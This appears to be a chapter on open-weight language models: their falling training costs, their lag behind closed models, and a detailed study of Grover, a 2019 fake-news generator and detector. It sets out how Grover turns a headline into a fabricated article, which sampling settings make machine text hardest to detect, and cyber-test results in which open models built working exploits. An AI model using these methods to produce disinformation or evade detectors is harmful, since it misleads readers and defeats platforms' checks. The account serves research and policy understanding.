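Pretraining itself gets cheaper every year for a model of fixed ability. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, develops nanochat, a compact program for training small language models. In a note that Willison (2026) reproduced on 31 January, Karpathy estimates that training the largest GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000, for 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. Nanochat now trains a model that scores slightly higher on CORE, which combines results from 22 tests, in 3.04 hours on eight H100s for about $73. The cost has fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

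It has kept falling since. By 5 February the record on nanochat's public leaderboard was 2.76 hours, and Mintlify estimates that a three-hour run costs about $20 on spare capacity that the cloud provider can reclaim at any time. A later summary, *NanoChat*, gives two hours and $48 at the normal price.

Karpathy's post *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* credits better hardware, software, algorithms and data for the fall in cost, without saying how much each contributed, but a rough estimate is possible. The price of a processor-hour fell from $8 to $3, a factor of 2.7, while the number of hours needed fell from 5,376 to about 24, a factor of 221. Even if each H100 does eight times as much work per hour as the unit it replaced, which is probably generous, software, algorithms and data together would still account for a factor of nearly 28.

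*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* separates two of these for the years since 2024, using a public contest in which entrants train a small model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Nearly all the improvement came from methods that need fewer operations. Code that runs the same operations faster contributed a factor of only about 1.1, perhaps because the starting program was already highly optimised. Faster code may have mattered much more between 2019 and 2024. The contest fixes the machine and the source of the text, so it can't measure the effect of newer chips or better data.

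The published GPT-2 checkpoint now saves its user $73 and an afternoon of training. Withholding those weights today would hardly stop anyone who can follow instructions and rent a server from training a model of that strength. The saving is still very large for recent models. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about 70 times as many as the 7-billion-weight example. At the same speed and rental price, that run would cost about $12 million.

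### Memory, data and skill

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take about 1,400 gigabytes of memory even at 4 bits each. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it sends each token through only a small part of the network, about 104 billion weights. That reduces the arithmetic by a factor of 27 but doesn't reduce the memory, because the next token may need a different part.

Moonshot advises running Kimi K3 on 64 or more linked processors, according to the cloud provider Hyperstack. A version made by volunteers, QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, stores most of the weights in 2.5 bits each and fits on one server with eight Nvidia H200s. Renting that server would cost at least $24 an hour, or about $17,500 a month, assuming an H200 costs at least as much to rent as an H100. A company can afford that, but most individuals would pay a hosting firm by the token and accept its terms.

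Most downloads are of much smaller models. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open-weight language models on the Hub and found that those with fewer than 10 billion weights accounted for about 75% of downloads. Models with 7 to 9 billion weights alone accounted for a third. Automated tests inflate these counts too, especially for small models, so actual use is probably less skewed toward them. Small models also improve quickly. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card reach the level of the best models within a year.

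Adapting a checkpoint takes data and skill as well as a machine. If people must write or check the 10 million tokens in the fine-tuning example, their time may cost far more than the computing. Even Karpathy's $73 run depends on training text that other people had already collected and filtered. LoRA is also more sensitive than full fine-tuning to the learning rate, the setting that controls how far each correction moves the weights. A beginner who copies a setting from another project can get a poor result without knowing why.

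For the most advanced models, adapting a checkpoint is expensive. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes Moonshot's October 2026 model as Kimi K3 with different training after pretraining. Moonshot used much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever succeeded, across hundreds of kinds of task. Anyone may start from the published K3 weights, but few could repeat that work. Moonshot also released the new weights, so others can use the result without repeating the training.

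### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Someone who relies on published checkpoints can do only what the best of them can do, plus whatever adaptation adds. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap between open-weight and closed models on 3 December by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched the score of the best open-weight model at that date. That model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 points on a general index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leading closed model scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

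The lag was only 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, and it will keep growing each day until someone publishes a better model. Several earlier flagship releases started roughly two to six months behind, including Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model at 71 days and DeepSeek-R1 at 130.

Epoch AI, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) make similar comparisons with their own collections of tests.

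| Source and date | Open-weight model | Subject of the tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best models since January | General | 4 months on average |
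| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of repairing software, CAISI measured 75.3% for GLM-5.2 and 81.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On CAISI's own private test, in which a model must rewrite a program in another programming language, the scores were 41.7% and 78.0%. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, and its questions may appear in the training data. *How far behind are open models* likewise finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also suggests that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often use open models through hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the originals. CAISI avoided this by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers.

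The gap between closed and open-weight models may be even wider on real work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The best closed models did well on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, but fell short on open-ended ones. Open-weight models struggled even with the clearly defined tasks.

Months are also a crude measure, because ability can jump a lot in a short time. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The strongest closed models gained full control of the target in an average of 20 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest closed models. Kimi K3 still completed the whole attack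 in one of ten attempts, on a network with no active defenders. GLM-5.2, released a month earlier, averaged 11 steps.

None of these estimates covers models that companies keep to themselves, so the gap to the best model in existence is larger. For some purposes the gap is smaller, because the public versions of the American closed models have outer safeguards that block dangerous requests. The two institutes ran those models without the safeguards in their joint tests. A member of the public who asks for help with an attack may get a refusal from the stronger closed model and a working answer from the weaker open one. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

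## How Grover wrote fake news and detected it

The largest Grover has 1.5 billion weights, as many as the largest GPT-2, and is small by today's standards. When it appeared in May 2019, OpenAI was still withholding the GPT-2 of that size. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, built Grover to find out what a propagandist could do with such a generator and how well a defender could detect the results. They took the approach from computer security, where defenders first work out how they would attack a system. They use "neural fake news" to mean deceptive news articles that a language model writes. They later revised the paper, and some numbers differ between the two versions.

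### An adversary and a verifier

Zellers and colleagues describe a contest between an adversary and a verifier. The adversary wants false stories that serve a purpose, such as attracting clicks for advertising revenue or promoting a political cause. The verifier, such as a social media platform, sorts news into real and fake. The adversary's stories must look real to both readers and the verifier.

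The verifier has unlimited real news to learn from but only a few fake stories from any particular adversary. This matches how platforms already worked. When a platform blocks an account for spreading disinformation, it can use that account's posts as training examples, but it has none from a new account.

The detectors in these experiments only classify articles as written by a person or a machine, not as true or false. The correct label is "human" for a lie that a person typed and "machine" for an accurate summary by a language model. Zellers and colleagues acknowledge that their detectors rely mainly on statistical features of the text and don't check its claims against evidence. Such a detector helps against fake news only to the extent that propagandists use text generators and honest publishers don't.

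### Writing an article field by field

GPT-2 can continue any opening, but it gives the user little other control. In 2019 people usually steered it by writing the first lines themselves. Grover instead treats a news article as five fields:

- the domain, meaning the website that publishes the article, which indirectly sets the style;
- the date;
- the authors;
- the headline;
- the body.

The model learns the joint probability of all five:

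$$p(\text{domain}, \text{date}, \text{authors}, \text{headline}, \text{body})$$

Each field is a sequence of tokens between an opening marker and a closing marker. To write a field, Grover adds the opening marker after the fields it already has, then generates tokens until it generates the closing marker.

A language model works from left to right, so the fields need an order. If the model had learned them only in the order listed above, an adversary who supplied a domain, a date and a headline but no authors could not practically generate the body. The body comes after the authors, so the program would have to go through every possible list of authors and add up the results, which would take far too much computation. Training the model on every possible order would solve this, but five fields have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders.

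Zellers and colleagues reduced the number of field orders the model had to learn. For each training article, the program randomly divided the five fields into two sets, sorted each set into the standard order, and placed one set after the other. Each field could go into either set, so there were 2⁵ = 32 ways to divide them. Six of these produced the same sequence, the standard order, so the model had 27 different sequences to learn instead of 120. The program also left out individual fields 10% of the time, and everything except the body 35% of the time, so that the model could write with incomplete information or none.

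With these sequences, an adversary can turn a headline, a domain and a date into a complete article in three steps. One of the paper's examples starts from the headline "Link found between autism and vaccines".

| Step | Fields the program supplies, in order | Field that Grover writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Domain, date, headline | Body |
| 2 | Domain, date, headline, body | Authors |
| 3 | Domain, date, authors, body | A new headline |

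In step 2 the authors come last in the sequence, so that Grover can invent a byline that suits the finished article. In step 3 the program drops the adversary's headline and has Grover write one that fits the body better. Each step uses a sequence that can occur in training. The step 2 sequence, for example, occurs when the authors are alone in the second set.

For the vaccine headline, Grover generated an article claiming that measles vaccination raises the chance of autism more than fivefold. The article attributes this false claim to the University of California San Diego and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, names a journal, and quotes a lead author with two degrees after his name. It imitates a medical news report well for a few paragraphs, but further down a supposed co-author recommends early vaccination because it *lowers* the risk of autism by 33%.

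The other examples are also convincing in form but wrong on facts. They include a column attributed to Paul Krugman of the *New York Times*, a review of a Sharknado film, and a funding announcement for an "Uber for Dogs". In a *Washington Post*-style story dated 29 May 2019, the House of Representatives votes to impeach Donald Trump. In it, Paul Ryan is still Speaker, though he had left Congress in January, and Trump plans to veto his own impeachment, which a president cannot do.

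### RealNews and the training run

To train Grover, Zellers and colleagues needed a large collection of news articles with all five fields. None existed, so they built RealNews from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They kept only pages from the 5,000 news sites that Google News indexed and used a program to extract the text, headline, authors and date from each page. They trained Grover on articles that the archive had collected from December 2016 to March 2019 and tested it on articles published in April 2019, which it could not have memorised. Without duplicates, RealNews came to 120 gigabytes, three times as much text as OpenAI had collected for GPT-2.

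Grover uses GPT-2's network design and comes in three sizes.

| Model | Layers | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Grover-Base | 12 | 124 million |
| Grover-Large | 24 | 355 million |
| Grover-Mega | 48 | 1.5 billion |

The first version of the paper listed the two smaller models at 117 million and 345 million parameters, the figures then used for GPT-2 models of the same design.

Training Grover-Mega took 800,000 steps, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens. That makes about 419 billion tokens, or roughly 20 passes through RealNews. By the rule of six operations per weight and token, the training took about 3.8 × 10²¹ operations, around a twentieth of the pretraining run for the 7-billion-weight example above. It ran for two weeks on 256 cores of Google's TPU v3 processors, which cost about $25,000 to rent.

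Even at this size, storing the usual running averages of earlier corrections would have taken so much memory that training Grover-Mega would have been "all but impossible" on this hardware. The researchers instead used Adafactor, which approximates the large table of averages with two lists of numbers, much as LoRA approximates a large matrix of changes with two thin matrices.

To measure how well Grover had learned to predict news, Zellers and colleagues used perplexity, a standard score for language models. For a text of n tokens it is

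$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

A model that always had to guess among ten equally likely tokens would have a perplexity of ten, so lower is better. Grover-Mega reached 8.7 on the bodies of the April articles when it had the other four fields. Those fields lowered the Grover models' perplexity by 0.6 to 0.9. Training only on news probably helped more. The two smaller Grover models had perplexities more than five points lower than those of GPT-2 models of the same size, which had learned from all kinds of web pages.

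### Choosing tokens from the nucleus

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and the program that runs it must choose one at each step. This choice affects how the text reads and how easily a detector can catch it. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) showed the problems with two obvious methods of choosing. Ari Holtzman and Yejin Choi worked on both that paper and Grover.

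One obvious method is to look for the most probable text. Beam search does this approximately by keeping several partial texts at a time and extending the ones with the highest total probability. When Holtzman and colleagues used it to have GPT-2 continue a story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, the output soon got stuck repeating the full Spanish name of a Mexican university. They found that nearly any phrase becomes more probable each time the text repeats it, so the search keeps choosing the repetition.

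The other method is to draw each token at random according to its probability. The same unicorn story then turned into nonsense about "Bolivian Cavalleros" who say "Lunch, marge." Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to the tail of the distribution, the tens of thousands of tokens to which the model gives a tiny probability each but too much in total. If the tail has 4% of the probability at every step, a text of 100 tokens will contain about four tokens from it, and one bad token can ruin a sentence.

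Their solution, nucleus sampling, cuts off the tail. The user sets a threshold p. At each step, the program finds the smallest set of tokens, V⁽ᵖ⁾, whose probabilities add up to at least p:

$$\sum_{x \in V^{(p)}} P(x \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}) \geq p$$

The program then scales the probabilities in this set so that they total one, and draws the next token only from the set. Suppose that after "The mayor" a model gives "said" a probability of 0.50, "announced" 0.30, "resigned" 0.12, and all other tokens 0.08 in total. With p = 0.9, the first two tokens total only 0.80, so the program adds "resigned" and stops at 0.92. The new probabilities are 0.50/0.92 = 0.54 for "said", 0.33 for "announced" and 0.13 for "resigned".

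An older method, top-k sampling, keeps a fixed number of tokens, such as the 40 most likely. That is too many after "The United States of", where only one continuation makes sense, and may be too few after "She bought a", where hundreds do. The nucleus instead changes size with the context, typically from one token to about a thousand. Grover mostly generated text with nucleus sampling, usually with p near 0.96. Setting p to 1 removes the cut-off, so the model can pick any token, as in free sampling.

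### What readers thought of the articles

Zellers and colleagues tested Grover-Mega's writing on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The articles fell into four classes of 100 each:

- news that people had written for outlets such as the *Guardian* and Reuters;
- articles that Grover wrote from the same domains, dates, authors and headlines;
- propaganda that people had written for sites such as Infowars and Natural News;
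- Grover's rewriting of that propaganda, with a new body and then a new headline.

Three workers rated each article from 1 to 3 on whether its style was consistent, whether its content made sense, and how trustworthy it was overall. Grover's news scored lower than human-written news, but its rewrites of propaganda scored higher than the originals. Rewriting raised the propaganda's average trustworthiness score from 2.19 to 2.42, a statistically significant increase.

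Raters judged trustworthiness by answering "Does the article read like it comes from a trustworthy source?" A score of 3 meant the rater felt the article could come from a news source they would trust, and a 2 meant that "something seems a bit fishy". The question measured whether an article sounded respectable, not whether readers believed its claims, changed their minds, would have shared it or thought a machine had written it.

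A published pair of articles shows how text can sound respectable without making sense. The original, from Natural News, attacks fluoride in drinking water and scored 1.7 for trustworthiness. Grover's rewrite in the style of the *Huffington Post* scored 2.7 for both trustworthiness and content, although it warns of "over-medicating the fluoride vaccine". Much of the gain in this case may come from replacing a shrill house style with a calm one. In another example, raters gave full marks for content to an article that describes a conference and never mentions a festival, although it appeared under a *Guardian* headline about a planned festival of Britain.

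A later study, *Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News* (Tan, Plummer and Saenko, 2020), found smaller differences. It used Grover to write articles from *New York Times* material and added photographs and captions. Workers found the genuine articles only marginally the most trustworthy. Because these came from a respected newspaper, they had no disreputable style for Grover to improve.

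Tan and colleagues also asked workers directly whether a person or a machine had written an article, this time showing only the headline and the text. The workers were given a hint to look for mismatches between the two. They correctly identified 68.8% of Grover's articles but only 49.2% of the real ones. Their average accuracy was 59%, compared with 50% for guessing, even though they knew that some of the articles were machine-written.

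### Training Grover to detect its own articles

The researchers turned Grover into a detector, or discriminator, by adding a classification head with two labels, "human" and "machine", and fine-tuning the whole network on labelled examples. The head classifies each article using a special token at its end.

The researchers used 10,000 real articles from April 2019 and 10,000 bodies that Grover wrote for other articles from that month. They used 5,000 of each kind for training, another 2,000 examples in total for choosing settings, and the remaining 8,000 for the final test. For each pairing of generator and detector, they tried several sampling settings and reported the one that made detection hardest.

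They gave the same task to BERT, to GPT-2 and to FastText, a simple program that classifies a text by its words and short phrases. For a fair comparison, they first trained BERT further on RealNews and extended it to handle texts of 1,024 tokens. The table shows how often the main detectors classified single articles correctly when Grover-Mega was the generator, where guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | Weights | First version of the paper | Revised version |
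|---|---|---|---|
| Grover-Mega | 1.5 billion | 92.0% | 91.6% |
| BERT-Large | About 340 million | 73.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% | 70.1% |
| Grover-Base | 124 million | 70.1% | 71.3% |

The paper's abstract gives 73% for the best rival detector, which matches BERT-Large's score in the first version. In the revised results, the best rival is GPT-2, with 70.1%. The comparison "92% against 73%" therefore comes from the first version.

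Either way, the contrast overstates Grover's advantage, because it compares a detector with 1.5 billion weights to rivals that were all less than a quarter of that size. Grover-Large, about the same size as BERT-Large, scored 80.8% in the first version. So of the 19 points between BERT-Large and Grover-Mega, about 8 come from using Grover instead of BERT and about 11 from using a bigger Grover.

Grover-Mega was also more closely related to the generator than a real verifier could expect its detector to be. The researchers started the detector from the checkpoint at step 700,000 and the generator from the one at step 800,000, to limit the overlap between the two. But both shared the first 700,000 steps of training, so the detector began as an earlier version of the generator. Grover-Large's result is better evidence that using a detector from the same model family helps, since it is a separate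 model, though it was also trained on RealNews.

The larger model had the advantage, whether it was the generator or the detector. When both were Grover models of the same size, detection accuracy was about 90% at all three sizes. A detector one size smaller than the generator was about 80% accurate, and a larger one was more than 98% accurate.

The task was easier when the detector compared two articles with the same headline and other details, one real and one written by Grover, and had to pick out Grover's. Grover-Mega scored 97.4% on this task in the first version. A platform rarely has such a pair, so the figure for single articles is more useful.

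Even 92% accuracy may be less useful than it sounds, since half of the test articles were machine-written. Suppose only 100 of 10,000 articles were machine-written and the detector misclassified 8% of each kind. It would catch 92 of the 100 but also flag 792 of the 9,900 human-written articles, so only about one in ten flagged articles would be machine-written. Zellers and colleagues want platforms to scan articles with such detectors but to keep people involved, partly because of false alarms. On the University of Washington's project page, *Grover*, the researchers call the detector "not a panacea" and warn that it may do worse in practice.

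### With few examples from the adversary

The main experiment gives the verifier 5,000 articles from the generator it is meant to detect, which conflicts with the premise that it has only a few. Zellers and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which the adversary used Grover-Mega with p = 0.96, a setting the verifier didn't know. The verifier received only a small number of Grover-Mega articles and could fill the rest of its 5,000 machine-written examples with output from a weaker Grover, with p chosen at random between 0.9 and 1 for each article.

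When 16 to 256 of the fake articles used to train the detector came from Grover-Mega and the rest came from the weaker Grover-Large, its accuracy was around 78%. Without the Grover-Large articles, accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than guessing. Accuracy rose towards 92% as the share of Grover-Mega articles grew.

A verifier with a smaller version of the adversary's generator can thus make its own training examples. This is the paper's best experimental support for publishing generators, but it covers only a narrow case, because the weaker models shared Grover-Mega's design, training data and five article fields. Such examples might help the verifier less if the adversary used an unrelated model.

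### Drift and the missing tail

A detector that doesn't check facts must find some other difference between human and machine text. Zellers and colleagues propose two, and an adversary who reduces one tends to increase the other.

The first is drift. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) named the underlying problem exposure bias. A language model is trained to predict each token from real text, but in use it predicts each token from its own output, including its mistakes. An odd token gives the model a context unlike its training data, which makes another odd token more likely, and the errors accumulate.

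To look for drift, Zellers and colleagues used Grover-Mega to measure perplexity at each position in the body of articles. Articles from free sampling had higher perplexity than human-written ones, and the gap widened further into the body. With p = 0.96, perplexity was lower and grew less.

Researchers disagree about how serious exposure bias is. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, gave a language model either real text or its own output to continue, and compared the results. If errors accumulate, the model should do better after real text, and the advantage should grow with the length of the opening. For openings of 20 to 60 tokens, the two scores differed by less than 1% on all five measures of quality and diversity. Even when the words in the opening were shuffled, the model recovered and wrote reasonable text. Arora, El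 Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, concluded instead that errors do accumulate and make the text worse, and that perplexity fails to capture this.

The findings of He and colleagues count more against drift as an explanation for bad writing than against drift as a clue for detectors. Their openings were much shorter than Grover's articles, which ran to 1,024 tokens, and their model was smaller and trained only on Wikipedia. A detector can also work when the text doesn't get worse, as long as it differs measurably from what people write. Still, the widening gap in Grover's perplexity doesn't prove that exposure bias caused it, since Grover's developers trained no version without exposure bias for comparison.

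The second difference is the missing tail. Nucleus sampling limits drift by refusing unlikely tokens, but people use unlikely words all the time. If a human writer's next token falls inside the nucleus with probability p, and each token is independent of the others, the chance that a text of n tokens never leaves the nucleus is

$$p^n$$

For p = 0.96 and n = 100, this probability is 0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.017, or 1.7%. At 500 tokens it is about one in a billion. An article that Grover writes with p = 0.96 stays inside the nucleus at any length. A verifier who could reproduce the nucleus exactly could therefore rule out this generator with this setting by finding a single token outside it. If the verifier attributed to Grover every article with no such token in its first 100, fewer than 2% of human writers would be wrongly accused.

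Later measurements support the formula's starting point. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran human-written fiction, news and encyclopedia articles through five open models. Between 4 and 5% of the tokens fell outside the nucleus at p = 0.95, and between 8 and 9% at p = 0.9. These shares are slightly below 5% and 10% because the nucleus's total probability usually exceeds p, as in the mayor example.

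The assumption that unlikely tokens occur independently is weaker. Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that these tokens may depend on one another, so the rate per token isn't enough to determine how often a whole passage avoids them. A report full of unusual names might contain dozens, while a plain weather report might contain none. If unlikely tokens cluster, more human texts will stay entirely inside the nucleus than the formula predicts.

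The missing tail could also explain why Grover detects its own articles better than BERT does. The generator's probabilities determine where the nucleus ends. A detector with similar probabilities can locate that cutoff accurately, while one that ranks tokens differently will often misjudge which tokens were allowed. Zellers and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis. They also suggest that the traces may be easiest to detect with a model that processes text from left to right, as Grover does and BERT doesn't.

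The adversary does best with an intermediate p, because articles drift at p = 1 and the missing tail becomes obvious when p is low. Detection was hardest with p roughly between 0.92 and 0.98, depending on the detector. The hardest value was considerably lower for BERT-Large than for Grover-Large, which is consistent with BERT getting little information from the missing tail. The researchers also tried generating many articles and keeping the ones most likely to pass as human-written, but this didn't work well for long texts.

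People and detectors respond to different features of generated text. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019), Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues sampled text from GPT-2 in three ways. They gave 192-token excerpts to fine-tuned BERT detectors and to university students who had practised on ten examples.

| How GPT-2's tokens were chosen | BERT's accuracy | Students' accuracy |
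|---|---|---|
| Top-k, from the 40 most likely | 88% | 64% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.96 | 81% | 77% |
| Free sampling | 79% | 71% |

Text generated with top-k sampling fooled the students most often and BERT least often. Top-k sampling avoids the strange words that people notice, but it overuses common ones, which a program can easily measure. Untrained Mechanical Turk workers scored about 50% on the same task, so even brief practice seems to have helped. Detectors trained on text from one sampling method did poorly on text from another. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) found a similar sensitivity to sampling settings with a newer model.

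Both traces are harder to detect in short texts. For nucleus and free sampling, the accuracy of the BERT detectors that Ippolito and colleagues trained rose from 55% on the shortest excerpts to about 81% at 192 tokens. In *Exploring Semantic Perturbations on Grover* (2021), a small student project with Grover-Large, Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues fed the detector a machine-written article one sentence at a time. The detector labelled the text "human" until it had at least five sentences, which is longer than many social media posts.

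## Why Grover was released, and how its code helped to reproduce GPT-2

Zellers and colleagues treated Grover's success at detecting its own articles as a reason to publish it. Three months earlier, OpenAI had withheld its largest GPT-2 model. By the end of August 2019, two students had used Grover's code to build and publish a model of the same size, while OpenAI was still withholding its own.

### OpenAI releases GPT-2 in stages

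When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, it released only the smallest of the four models. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the work and publish the result, but believed that withholding the larger models would limit how many organisations could do so at first and give everyone else more time to discuss the consequences.

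That month, the digital-rights group EFF complained that OpenAI was hinting at dangers without backing them up, but it left open whether withholding the model was right. A post from fast.ai, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), set out a case for release because that side had received little thoughtful attention, but it took no final position either. *Training Optimus Prime, M.D.* (2019), a paper on generating medical exam questions, points out that because the full model was withheld, outside researchers could not check its performance and could retrain only the smaller versions.

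In May OpenAI released a second model and announced a policy of staged release, with larger versions to follow while it watched for misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, describes the whole nine months as one staged process. MIT Technology Review called the May announcement a revision of the company's stance. The February post supports the magazine's reading, since in it OpenAI promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months.

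| 2019 | OpenAI | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| February | Releases GPT-2 with 124 million weights | |
| May | Releases 355 million weights | The Grover team presents its model |
| June | | The Grover team publishes its code and smaller models; a student in Munich announces a private reproduction of the largest GPT-2 |
| August | Releases 774 million weights | Nvidia trains a similar model with 8.3 billion weights; students at Brown University publish OpenGPT-2, with 1.5 billion |
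| September | | The Grover team makes its largest model public |
| November | Releases 1.5 billion weights | |

The early announcements give 117 and 345 million weights for the two smaller GPT-2 models because OpenAI had miscounted them.

In November OpenAI explained why it was willing to publish the largest model. Survey respondents had given that model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 for the model released in August. The 355-million-weight model had scored 6.07. OpenAI had also seen no strong evidence of misuse. Other groups had released larger models in the meantime, but OpenAI completed its staged release as planned so that later developers could study it as a full example.

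### Grover's access policy and its cost

The Grover team put its code and the weights of the two smaller models online in June. Researchers who wanted Grover-Mega, the largest model, had to apply, and the team checked each applicant. That July, Rowan Zellers reported in *Why We Released Grover*, an article in The Gradient, that more than 30 research teams had received the weights. Everyone else could try the model through a web demo. Zellers wrote that OpenAI's staged release partly inspired this policy.

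The restriction lasted about three months. On 17 September 2019 the University of Washington team announced on Grover's code page that anyone could download Grover-Mega without filling in a form. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, has a copy of the notice with the same date. The team's reasons were that several months had passed, that other groups had published large language models, and that Grover-Mega was expensive to run and of little use outside research. The team still required an application for RealNews, the training data.

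Google charged $0.30 an hour for each processor core. Two weeks contain 336 hours, so training Grover-Mega cost

256 cores × 336 hours × $0.30 = $25,805,

which Zellers and colleagues round to $25,000. Collecting the data used another $10,000 in Amazon cloud credits. Together these explain the $35,000 that Zellers gave in July as the cost of training. Neither figure includes salaries or the smaller models, and the calculation covers a single successful run. The total is close to Karpathy's later estimate of $43,000 for the original GPT-2.

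Zellers cited this price in arguing for release, and argued that the models of 2019 could do only limited harm, that other people could easily reproduce them, and that researchers working on defences needed the weights.

### How much harm the 2019 models could do

Zellers argued that Grover and GPT-2 could not yet write news as well as people. A news article is several paragraphs long and draws on wide knowledge of the world, so a model has many chances to make a mistake that a reader or a detector can catch. A propagandist also needs text that stays closely on message, with a suitable headline and byline. Producing this would take a lot of human labour even with Grover, which offered more control than GPT-2. The Grover paper uses stronger language, calling the threats "real and dangerous", but the two positions are compatible because Zellers expected the serious danger to come from larger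 models that adversaries would train themselves.

Experiments with GPT-2 weaken the claim about labour. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University had the model continue a *New York Times* story from its first one or two paragraphs. They generated 20 versions with each model size and kept the three or four most readable, a selection that takes minutes. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers judged such articles credible, compared with 83% for real *Times* articles. In a follow-up, Kreps and McCain replaced the human selection with a script that removed obvious faults, and OpenAI cited the resulting credibility scores in November. Many readers who noticed errors explained them away because the overall story seemed plausible.

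Getting a model to keep to a chosen viewpoint was also easier than Zellers suggested. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist. The resulting models wrote text broadly consistent with each ideology. Both experiments suggest that a small group could have produced usable propaganda with modest effort, though neither measured whether the text changed readers' minds.

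Zellers also relied on detection, since Grover could identify its own articles with at least 92% accuracy. Detection protects readers only if a platform runs the detector and can act on the results. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time. At 99.9%, the 792 false alarms in the earlier example of 10,000 articles would fall to about ten.

OpenAI's monitoring is the best evidence from 2019 of actual misuse. Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible offenders into three groups: people with few skills or resources, people who could program a tool such as a spam generator, and well-funded groups such as state agencies. The researchers watched public forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. Some users discussed misusing GPT-2, apparently because of the press coverage, but they showed little technical understanding, and these discussions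 had declined by mid-May. OpenAI found no malicious code being shared and no large-scale misuse. It concluded that the danger from less skilled offenders was less immediate than it had thought.

This method could not show much about state agencies, which don't plan their operations on public forums. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models, and said it could not devote significant resources to countering the most capable groups. Zellers's claim of limited harm therefore holds for the people OpenAI could observe, but their lack of skill or interest may have limited the harm more than the quality of the models' text did.

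The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended withholding the model on more general grounds. It argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce, and that people had never depended so heavily on social media for the truth. This was a reply to people who had compared GPT-2 with Photoshop, which also makes fakes possible and which society has learned to live with. OpenAI's monitoring suggests that the essay's argument applied better to later models with simple interfaces than to the GPT-2 of 2019. The monitoring doesn't refute the argument, because it covered only a few months and models that were hard for beginners to use.

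### How two students reproduced GPT-2

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen were master's students in computer science at Brown University, with no previous experience of language modelling. In August 2019, shortly after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter model, they and their colleagues published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 (*OpenGPT-2*). They had the GPT-2 paper and OpenAI's smaller models, but OpenAI had withheld the training code and the dataset.

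The students used Grover's code in place of GPT-2's missing training code because Grover-Mega had the same design and size as the largest GPT-2. They changed the training task so that the model learned from ordinary web text instead of the five fields of a news article. They kept nearly all of Grover's settings, which had already worked on a similarly large body of text.

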